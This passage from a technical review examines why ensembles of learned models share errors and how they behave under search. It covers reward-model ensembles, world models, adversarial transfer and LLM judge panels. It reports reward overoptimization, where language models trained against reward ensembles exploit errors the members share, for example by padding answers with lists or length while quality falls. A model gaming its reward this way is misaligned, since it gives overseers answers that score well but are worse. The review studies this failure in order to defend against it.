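If each model has error variance σ², the models' disagreement (the expected variance of their predictions around their average) and the error variance of the average add up to exactly σ². Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging has already removed. For five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is only 0.08σ² and the average has an error variance of 0.92σ². With a correlation of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.72σ² and the error variance is 0.28σ². The second ensemble looks less certain because its models disagree more, but its average is much more accurate.

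No cleverer statistic can recover the common error from the estimates. Let h(x) be any function that averages zero over the plans. Then

Vⱼ(x) = v(x) + eⱼ(x) = [v(x) + h(x)] + [eⱼ(x) − h(x)].

True values of v + h with errors of eⱼ − h would thus produce exactly the same estimates, from every member and for every plan, as true values of v with errors of eⱼ, and nothing computed from the estimates can distinguish the two cases. In particular, h could be the common error itself. Five models that all overrate fast corners produce the same numbers as five models without any common error in a world where fast corners really are that good. To tell which world they are in, users need something from outside the ensemble, such as a prior for the true values or measured outcomes. (Afrin and Shihab propose two independent outside measures of quality.)

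Disagreement can still be a useful warning, because a shortage of data often increases both parts of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests a robot's world model and finds that disagreement tracks error after controlling for the run and how far ahead the model predicts. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which compares five training runs of another world model, disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with error under a task policy, but only 0.03 under random actions.

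*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that disagreement between ensemble members can fail to warn of error. It studies the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of learning agents. This type of model compresses images into a small set of numbers and predicts how those numbers change. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tended to drift back to familiar states, although the simulated robot did not. The ensemble members had plenty of data about the familiar states and agreed about them, so disagreement fell while the real error stayed high. Where those states also brought high rewards, the model overestimated the return. The evidence for the drift comes from plots of selected runs, and the paper describes it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

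### A bound for the best of K plans

Suppose a planner draws K plans and keeps the one with the highest average estimate. Afrin and Shihab bound the loss if the average's error ē has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g. Formally, E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²g/2) for every λ, a condition called sub-Gaussian. Then

expected overstatement ≤ √(2g ln K), and expected regret ≤ 2√(2g ln K).

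An offset in the ensemble's estimates adds to the overstatement but not to the regret.

For the overstatement, the chosen plan's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. The exponential of λ times that largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so its expectation is at most K·exp(λ²g/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected largest error by (ln K)/λ + λg/2, and minimizing over λ gives √(2g ln K). For the regret, the chosen plan has the highest estimate, so the best plan can be better than it by no more than the difference between their errors, which is at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the K errors.

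For normally distributed errors, g is the variance of the average's error. With σ = 1, a correlation of 0.6 and 256 plans, the bound on the overstatement is 3.33 for one model, 2.75 for five and 2.58 for an unlimited number of models. A larger search can cancel this reduction. The bound returns to 3.33 at about 3,500 plans for five models and at about 10,300 plans for an unlimited number.

In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. The regret bound is therefore a poor estimate of the planner's actual loss.

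Measuring the variances and correlations doesn't show whether the condition on the tails holds. A model with a rare but very large error, such as the one on the fast corners, may have a modest error variance and still need a far larger g. For a search that learns from earlier scores, the bound holds only if each new plan's error meets the same condition given everything the search has seen. A planner that adjusts its plans to raise the estimate violates this requirement, so the bound fails for an ensemble as it did for a single model.

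### Why separately trained models share errors

Ensemble members trained on the same records have the same gaps, such as the missing fast corners, and learn the labellers' consistent mistakes. Missing variables also cause shared errors. If the records don't include the road surface, each member learns an average over dry and icy roads. All of them then overrate fast corners on ice, and adding more members doesn't remove that error.

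*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) examines forecasts of software project costs. In four collections of past projects, the errors of different statistical models had correlations between 0.54 and 0.97. One collection also recorded a person's first estimate of each project. In that collection, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the person's errors. The study links the correlation among the models' errors to their shared predictors and training projects. The people who made the estimates may have known things that the data left out, though the low correlation alone doesn't prove it.

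Models can also share an error because they fill a gap in the data in the same way. Each type of model has an inductive bias, a tendency to fit some patterns rather than others when the data allow both. All analysts who fitted a straight line to the tent-shaped drug response would have recommended the same useless dose.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove how strong this effect can be for models with more parameters than data points, which can fit their training data exactly. Their simplified neural network has a layer of randomly drawn features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. All members fit the same data and differ only in the random draw. The average of infinitely many such models turns out to equal, for every input, a single model with infinitely many features. If V∞(x) is that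 model's estimate, each member's error is

eⱼ(x) = [V∞(x) − v(x)] + [Vⱼ(x) − V∞(x)].

The first bracketed expression is the error all members share, and the second is the error specific to each member. A large ensemble of small networks therefore gives the same answers as one enormous network, including its mistakes. Disagreement among members measures how far a typical member's answer is from that network's, or roughly how much the member's estimate would change if it had more capacity. This disagreement can be small even where data are scarce.

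The equality is exact without regularization and approximate with a little. In experiments on California house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks also did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The theorem doesn't cover members trained on different data or members too small to fit their data. When members are too small, averaging them works as a kind of regularization.

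Changing the type of network doesn't necessarily help much. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten learned weather models that have very different designs but rely on much the same record of past weather. For a standard measure of air pressure patterns, the squared error of the ten-model average was 50% of the members' average squared error one day ahead, and 62% eight days ahead. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been 10%. The models tended to make their largest errors in the same places.

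Developers also adapt many models from the same pretrained network, so these models inherit its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the same base architecture or from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

### Adversarial examples that transfer

An adversarial example built to fool one network transfers if it also fools another, whose inner workings the attacker may never have seen. Transfer is direct evidence that a search can find errors that models share. In the linear example, a plan that points along one member's error vector has an error of 1.0 in that member and 0.6 in every other, so the five-member average overrates it by 0.68. An attacker who searches the average directly can find a plan that it overrates by 0.82.

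Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile features predicts that images designed to fool one network can also fool others, because networks trained on the same pictures can learn the same fragile patterns. The examples that Crawford and colleagues designed to fool only one network correspond to errors that only one model in an ensemble makes. The attack on KataGo also occasionally worked against other Go programs.

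Whether an adversarial example built against one network also fools another depends on what the networks have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared architecture mattered more for one type of attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 image classifiers, found that examples built against networks trained to resist attacks transferred significantly better than those built against ordinary networks. Perhaps the training had removed weaknesses specific to each network and left mostly shared ones.

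*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work showing that it is almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen network, and that people often overstate the practical danger. This is less reassuring for planners, because a planner that uses an ensemble can query the average any number of times and doesn't depend on an example that fools one member happening to fool the others.

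### How large the common part is without a search

Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They are useful for testing averaging because the answers are numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 language models. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

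Each of their teams consisted of thirty answers from the same model. Averaging the thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers had scattered around the right value for every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The thirty answers to a given question were practically independent, but they scattered around the wrong value. The model's average error on each question accounted for a median of 91% of its error variance.

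Discussion brought team members' answers closer together but didn't make them much more accurate. In teams of five, two rounds of revision reduced the spread of the answers by 93%, but the variance of the average error on each question fell by only about 1%.

When two answers to the same question came from different models, their errors had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 when they came from the same model. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated across its answers to the same question. The models' estimates were also too high on average, and averaging across models didn't reduce this bias at all. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and all ran with extended reasoning switched off, so larger reasoning models may do better.

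Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

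*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Developers also use panels of language models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent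 judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives an error rate for yes-or-no questions that no rule for combining the models' answers can beat. It assumes that each model errs when a hidden normal variable falls below a threshold, and that the hidden variables of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model has accuracy α, the error rate of an infinite ensemble is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if each model is 80% accurate and the hidden correlation is 0.6, an infinite ensemble still errs 14% of the time.

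Epidemic forecasts also have correlated errors. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, analysed the COVID-19 forecasts that research groups submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The models' errors in forecasting cases had an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. They attribute the correlation to similar methods and the same few data sources, mainly counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

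They also quote an evaluation of 28 models, in which the median model had 87% of the error of a naive forecast that simply repeats the latest figure. The ensemble had 66%. If 28 equally good, unbiased models each had 87% and a correlation of 0.60, the variance formula would predict 68% for their average, close to the actual result. This is only a rough check, because the evaluation covered forecasts of deaths, not cases. With independent errors the prediction would be 16%. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own example exaggerates the benefit of independence, because it divides the absolute error by the number of models instead of by its square root.)

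The table applies the formulas to these measurements and to figures from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which compares panels of language models on reasoning problems. It assumes each correlation is the same for every pair of models.

| Estimates | Source | Error correlation | Error variance left with five members | Most that an unlimited ensemble is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software costs, one collection | *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* | 0.92 | 94% | 1.1 models |
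| Fermi questions, one model asked repeatedly | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 92% | 1.1 |
| Fermi questions, different models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 67% | 1.7 |
| Reasoning, one model asked repeatedly | *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 74% | 1.5 |
| Reasoning, models from different families | *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.47 | 58% | 2.1 |
| Fit of résumés to jobs | Kim and colleagues | 0.65 | 72% | 1.5 |
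| COVID-19 cases | Dudley and Eisenberg | 0.60 | 68% | 1.7 |
| Weather one day ahead | Garg and colleagues | 0.51 | 61% | 2.0 |
| Relations between sentences | Kohli | 0.39 | 51% | 2.6 |

Some of these correlations overstate how strongly the models' own errors are correlated. Each study compares all its models with the same recorded answer, so any noise in that answer looks like an error the models share. A storm that nobody could have foreseen makes every weather model look wrong together, but this doesn't count as model error because the true value is defined as an average over good and bad luck. If such luck made up a third of the measured error variance, a measured correlation of 0.60 would correspond to 0.40 between the models' real errors. Wrong answer keys can have a similar effect, though they seem to matter little for the Fermi questions. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5%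 of questions with suspicious answers, the average error across models changed by about 5%.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all of them fail at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, each pair still errs independently, yet all three are wrong on one question in four. The language models tested on one set of mathematics problems all failed together on 5.2% of them, about two and a half times as often as a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. On 130 graduate-level science questions, by contrast, 52 models never all failed on the same question. Joint failures matter most for a planner, because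 its search may favor exactly the plans that every model overrates.

### Which gains from mixing models are real

For any plan, the squared error of the models' average prediction equals their average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. In expected squared error, averaging is therefore never worse than picking one of the models at random, and it is better whenever they disagree. In the Fermi study, a mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models.

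Beating the ensemble's best member is harder. Suppose two unbiased models have an error correlation of 0.6. Their equally weighted average is more accurate than the better model only if the worse model's typical error is less than 23% larger than the better model's. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 5%. Unequal weights help, but the worse model should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the better model's typical error to the worse model's.

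This explains why mixing models often helps little. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 combinations of their models, and none did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. That team had an average error of 1.63 orders of magnitude, while single answers from the five similar models were off by 2.08 to 2.32. The error of a five-model mixture depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. Kohli's nine judges were right on 72.0% of the items as a panel, and the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. In two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

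These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the researchers identified the best member after seeing the results. The forecasters couldn't know in advance which of the 28 COVID-19 models would do best, and the top score among 28 tends to overstate that model's skill (the optimizer's curse). The best model in that evaluation had 67% of the naive forecast's error, and the ensemble matched it. The ensemble in the agency's influenza forecasts didn't match the best model, ranking second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

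Combining different models helps most when they are about equally accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of different models with repeated answers from one model, at the same average accuracy, and found that combined accuracy improved more where errors were less correlated. But on two hard benchmarks where the models were evenly matched, mixing models gave almost no gain. Turkmen and colleagues chose models by how much new information each added about the correct answer, and on three datasets this worked better than choosing the most accurate models.

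When models are equally accurate, averaging a few different ones reduces error more than averaging many similar ones. The average of two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is as accurate as the average of infinitely many with a correlation of 0.6. Retraining a model with another seed is unlikely to produce such a pair, because both versions would have the same data and the same gaps. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that epidemic modellers use new sources of data, and mention that only a few groups used data on wastewater, mobility or internet searches. A firm could similarly add the judgement of someone who has inspected the site, as long as that person's errors are not much larger than the model's.

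## How well do ensembles hold up when a search is run against them?

The correlations in the previous section come from fixed lists of questions and forecasts, with no search for high scores. When a search is run against an ensemble, the result also depends on whether the user averages the estimates or combines them another way.

### Four ways to combine estimates

The simplest rules take the mean, median or minimum of the members' estimates. A fourth rule subtracts a multiple λ of the disagreement from the mean, so a plan needs a higher mean if the members disagree about it. Some researchers measure disagreement by the standard deviation and others by the variance.

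The table shows how these rules score a plan whose true value is zero when some of five members make an error of 10 and the rest make none. The last column uses the standard deviation with λ = 1.

| Members in error | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overrates the plan | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Three overrate it | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1.1 |
| All five overrate it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
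| One underrates it | −2 | 0 | −10 | −6 |

The mean works well if the members' errors are moderate and tend to cancel, but a search can exploit one member with very large errors. The median is safe as long as fewer than half of the members overrate the plan. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the plan. But one member that underrates a good plan is enough to rule it out. Subtracting disagreement assumes that members differ most where their average is most inflated, and it requires choosing the penalty weight λ.

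None of these rules reduces an error that all members share. Adding the same error c(x) to every estimate shifts the mean, the median and the minimum by c(x) and leaves the disagreement between members unchanged.

A strong search can also find a plan that the cautious rules overrate when the members' errors are only partly shared. In the linear example, all five members overrated the plan with the highest mean by the same 0.52, so its minimum equals its mean and its disagreement is zero. Every other plan has a lower mean, and caution can only reduce its score further. Taking the minimum or subtracting any multiple of the disagreement therefore selects the same plan, with the same overstatement. Real members rarely agree this exactly, so caution does change the choice.

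The median and the minimum also need estimates on a common scale. Reward models trained on preferences between two answers to the same prompt learn only the difference in quality, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. If the constants differ, the minimum may just select the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores towards zero.

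### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Reward models are a useful test of learned value estimates under heavy optimization because developers use them to improve language models, whose answers play the role of plans. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, changing only the random seed, to produce 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, answer as a helpful assistant, and summarize news articles accurately.

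On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries of the same post, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Each model also overrated the summaries it chose. It gave them an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Checking with a model that had the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as checking with one that had different pretraining. Even models with different pretraining probably missed some of it, since all the models had learned from the same preferences.

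The next table gives win rates for the largest models. A win rate is how often the chosen output beat one from the original language model, as scored by a still larger reward model.

| Scoring by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

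On summaries, an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining cut losses by about a third, compared with about a seventh for five with the same pretraining. The rule for combining the models' scores made less difference. With different pretraining, the win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on this task.

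The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but by its ratings, further optimization made the outputs worse in more cases.

Choosing among 64 answers is a fairly weak search compared with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself over thousands of steps to raise its score. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a smaller penalty allows a stronger search. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, cutting the penalty weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models. For ensembles that averaged five reward models, the score fell from −0.46 to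 −1.31 with the same pretraining and from −0.34 to −0.82 with different pretraining. At the middle size, the same change lowered the score from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for ensembles with different pretraining.

### Errors that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the optimized language models' answers. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the mean of five models with different pretraining, about half of the answers were lists. Three of the five members produced the same result when used alone. The preference data gave no evidence that people wanted so many lists, though a list isn't necessarily a bad answer.

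Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and optimization greatly amplified this preference. In the news task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. The ensemble did little to prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them.

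Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it for cases far from the training data. Optimization moves the outputs toward those distant cases, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Shortly before, Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles could practically eliminate this kind of failure. Their main experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters each, with the same pretraining and training data but different seeds. They chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, a much larger search than the best of 64. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the training preferences and measured the true quality of the chosen answers. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preferences at random to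 imitate disagreement between human raters.

When the preferences were noisy, searching for the highest mean score across the ensemble eventually lowered true quality, but searching for the highest minimum, or the highest mean minus half the variance, did not. All three rules gave better final results than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably. When the researchers optimized the ensemble's mean with noisy preferences, disagreement among its members grew to about two and a half times its initial level, compared with growth of only about 20% when they penalized disagreement.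 Optimizing the mean evidently led to answers that only some members overrated.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably what counted as the truth. Coste and colleagues used the large reward model to define quality, so if it scored long answers higher, long answers were better by that experiment's standard. They reversed preferences at random, so these errors favored no particular feature. Small models with different seeds can fit such noise differently, and an ensemble can then detect or average out much of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain accidental patterns that every model learns. They also looked for specific shared errors, which a comparison of average scores could easily have missed.

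This would also explain why the two studies disagree about the mean. A cautious rule helps when most of the error is specific to individual members, but it mainly discards good answers when most of the error is shared. Neither study measured the two parts of the error directly.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) again used a larger reward model as the ground truth. Its ensemble was a single network with three output layers, yet it still reduced the damage from optimization. Members that share nearly all their parameters can therefore help in this setting, but they seem unlikely to catch the errors in human preferences that separately pretrained models missed.

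### Reward-model ensembles in 2026

An ensemble can fail under search even when its members come from different developers, which might reduce the errors they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested such an ensemble on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to the answer "Yes". The language model solved more problems at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The Qwen evaluator was the model being trained, so only the other three judges were fixed, and they didn't prevent the decline.

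Afrin and Shihab also used GSM8K and compared every combination of five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of them, so the regret was much larger than the success rate. Using all five judges raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over an average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and also reduced the overstatement.

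The six rules tested included the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the error covariance. Success rates ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and no rule was reliably better than the mean. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so differences between rules were hard to detect. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Another approach merges several models into one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of a network into eight "experts", trained them together on human preferences, and averaged their parameters to get a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the merged model generally scored higher than ensembles of four reward models that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, but its score also declined after its peak. The judge, a larger reward model, had again learned from the same preferences,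 so the comparison can't show whether merging removes errors that come from the data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging helps. It proves that gains in the learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the original language model's outputs, and then derives how quickly an ensemble average converges. Errors shared by the ensemble's members still limit how close averaging can bring the learned reward to the true one.

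### Ensembles of world models

Researchers used ensembles for planning before they applied them to reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how PETS scores a sequence of actions. The planner draws many possible next states from the models, feeds each one back in to predict the following step, and repeats this until the sequence ends. It then scores the sequence by the rewards along these simulated paths.

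PETS doesn't subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models in its ensemble. On a simulated running task, it matched two leading methods that learn without a world model, using 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other. It also collected new data by carrying out its own plans, which could reveal its models' errors.

Penalties became common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r(s, a) for action a in state s by

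r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures the world model's uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes u as typically being ensemble disagreement. In MOPO itself, however, each member predicts a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest of these. Members that make identical predictions can all report a large standard deviation, and members that contradict one another can all report a small one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no theoretical guarantee.

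*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) did use disagreement. It treats an action as unknown if any two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In the simulation, taking an unknown action ends the run in a state with a very low reward. MOPO's softer penalty lets a planner take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

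Both methods did well on standard tests with simulated robots. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the same learning method without the penalty on 12 sets of records, scaling scores so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The penalty improved the average score on 11 of them, in one case from 9.7 to 63.3, though results often varied widely between training runs. On the twelfth set, which came from a hopping robot, the penalty reduced the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while simply imitating the records scored 111.9.

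In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after training on records of running straight ahead. The penalty raised the return from 14 to 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run. Kidambi and colleagues reported that their method had the best result in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

Ensemble disagreement seems to be a reasonable measure of error on such tasks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties during simulated runs of the hopping robot, and the variance across the ensemble followed the true prediction error most closely. The uncertainty measures were also more closely related to prediction error than to distance from the recorded data. A planner needs them to track error, because an unfamiliar state does no harm if the model predicts it correctly.

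### Why members should learn separately

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied ensembles of value functions, which estimate the total future reward from an action without predicting the states in between. A value function learns partly from its own estimates, because its training target for an action is the immediate reward plus its slightly discounted estimate for the next state.

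Many earlier methods trained every ensemble member on the same cautious target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation of all members' estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can make the final estimates too optimistic. A network generalizes between states, so lowering its estimate in one state can raise it in another. With a shared target, the method subtracts the members' disagreement at every step, and this generalization may then turn the penalty into a bonus. In a simulation with linear models, this happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 runs.

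If each member learns from its own target, its estimates develop separately from the others'. The method subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, the result can't exceed the mean.

The difference was large in practice. The hardest tests required a simulated four-legged robot to cross a maze, using records of runs along other paths. In the two large-maze tests, ensembles of 64 separately trained members scored 72.6 and 71.4, and ensembles of four scored 46.8 and 58.2. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from the separately trained version by only two lines. Ensembles whose members shared most of one network used less compute, but they also failed with most settings.

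Even these members had the same architecture and were trained on the same records, so they could still share errors. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that an additional penalty for departing from the recorded behavior could be necessary when the records came only from experts, because those records had no examples of bad actions and the ensemble therefore had no data for evaluating them. On simpler tasks with such narrow records, larger ensembles brought no noticeable gain.

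### A navigation task where the penalty backfired

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested disagreement as a measure of danger. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It could measure distances to nearby objects but couldn't directly observe the obstacles' motion. At each step, the planner compared 50 action sequences and added a risk penalty to each one's score. Wang kept the planner and world model fixed while changing the penalty and its weight.

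| Weight of the risk term | Disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The figures are the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision. Penalizing disagreement raised this share from 26% to 34%, while the other three terms reduced it to between 1% and 14%. The collision predictor was a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded actions, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The last two terms used the obstacles' currently observed positions.

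Disagreement predicted danger poorly because the members agreed about visible obstacles. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall and −0.06 near moving obstacles. The members disagreed more in open areas, where a collision was unlikely, so the penalty may have pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

In the same paper, averaging three models of one type reduced the squared prediction error from 1.18 to 0.90, but the collision rate was 38%, compared with 18% for a single model of that type. The lower prediction error evidently didn't lead to better plans here, though the paper doesn't establish why.

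These results come from one simulated task, with at most three ensemble members and a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. Wang notes that disagreement penalties work better when the agent observes everything and the environment changes smoothly. The reductions are too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 26% to 34% may be partly due to chance, since the 95% interval around each figure extends about six points either way and the paper reports no test of the rise. The paper also lists collision rates for its four world models, but none is 26%, so it's unclear which model the comparison used.

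Wang's comparison also put disagreement at a greater disadvantage than the earlier tests with simulated robots did. Apart from the risk term, the planner's cost function included only distance to the goal and the effort of moving, so only the risk term could steer the planner away from obstacles. The other risk terms in the comparison did this, but disagreement was not designed to. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using disagreement as a general measure of danger, but weaker evidence against using it to correct a planner's inflated estimates.

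### When disagreement gives a warning

Disagreement is most useful when ensemble members make different predictions where data is missing. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models that quickly find answers some reward models in an ensemble score too highly but others do not. The growing disagreement measured by Coste and colleagues fits this pattern, as does MOReL's success in keeping planners away from actions on which its members differ. In these cases, a cautious rule can reject a plan that the mean prediction would favor.

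Disagreement among ensemble members fails as a warning when something pushes them all towards the same answer. A slight preference for long summaries in the training data did this in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. The drift back to familiar states that Berger and colleagues observed in world models had a similar effect. Disagreement can also be low when the members correctly predict a harmful event, such as a collision with a visible obstacle.

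Wang recommends checking how well a warning signal predicts actual outcomes on held-out cases before giving it to a planner. On that basis, Wang would have rejected disagreement as a signal in the navigation task. Passing the check is less informative than failing it, because the held-out cases may not resemble the plans that a search will find. A planner that penalizes disagreement discards the overrated plans on which the ensemble's members differ and keeps those on which they agree. Their agreement about the winning plan is therefore weaker evidence than agreement about a plan picked at random.

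## What must a correction assume about a learned model's error?

An ensemble's estimates alone cannot distinguish an error that every member makes from real value, so correcting such errors requires an assumption about them. Researchers have tried four assumptions: the errors are normal with a known covariance, they stay below some limit on every plan, they are small on average and the data cover the chosen plans, or the true world is among a stated set of models. Each assumption supports a guarantee, but a search over plans can make any of them fail.

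### Normal errors with a known covariance

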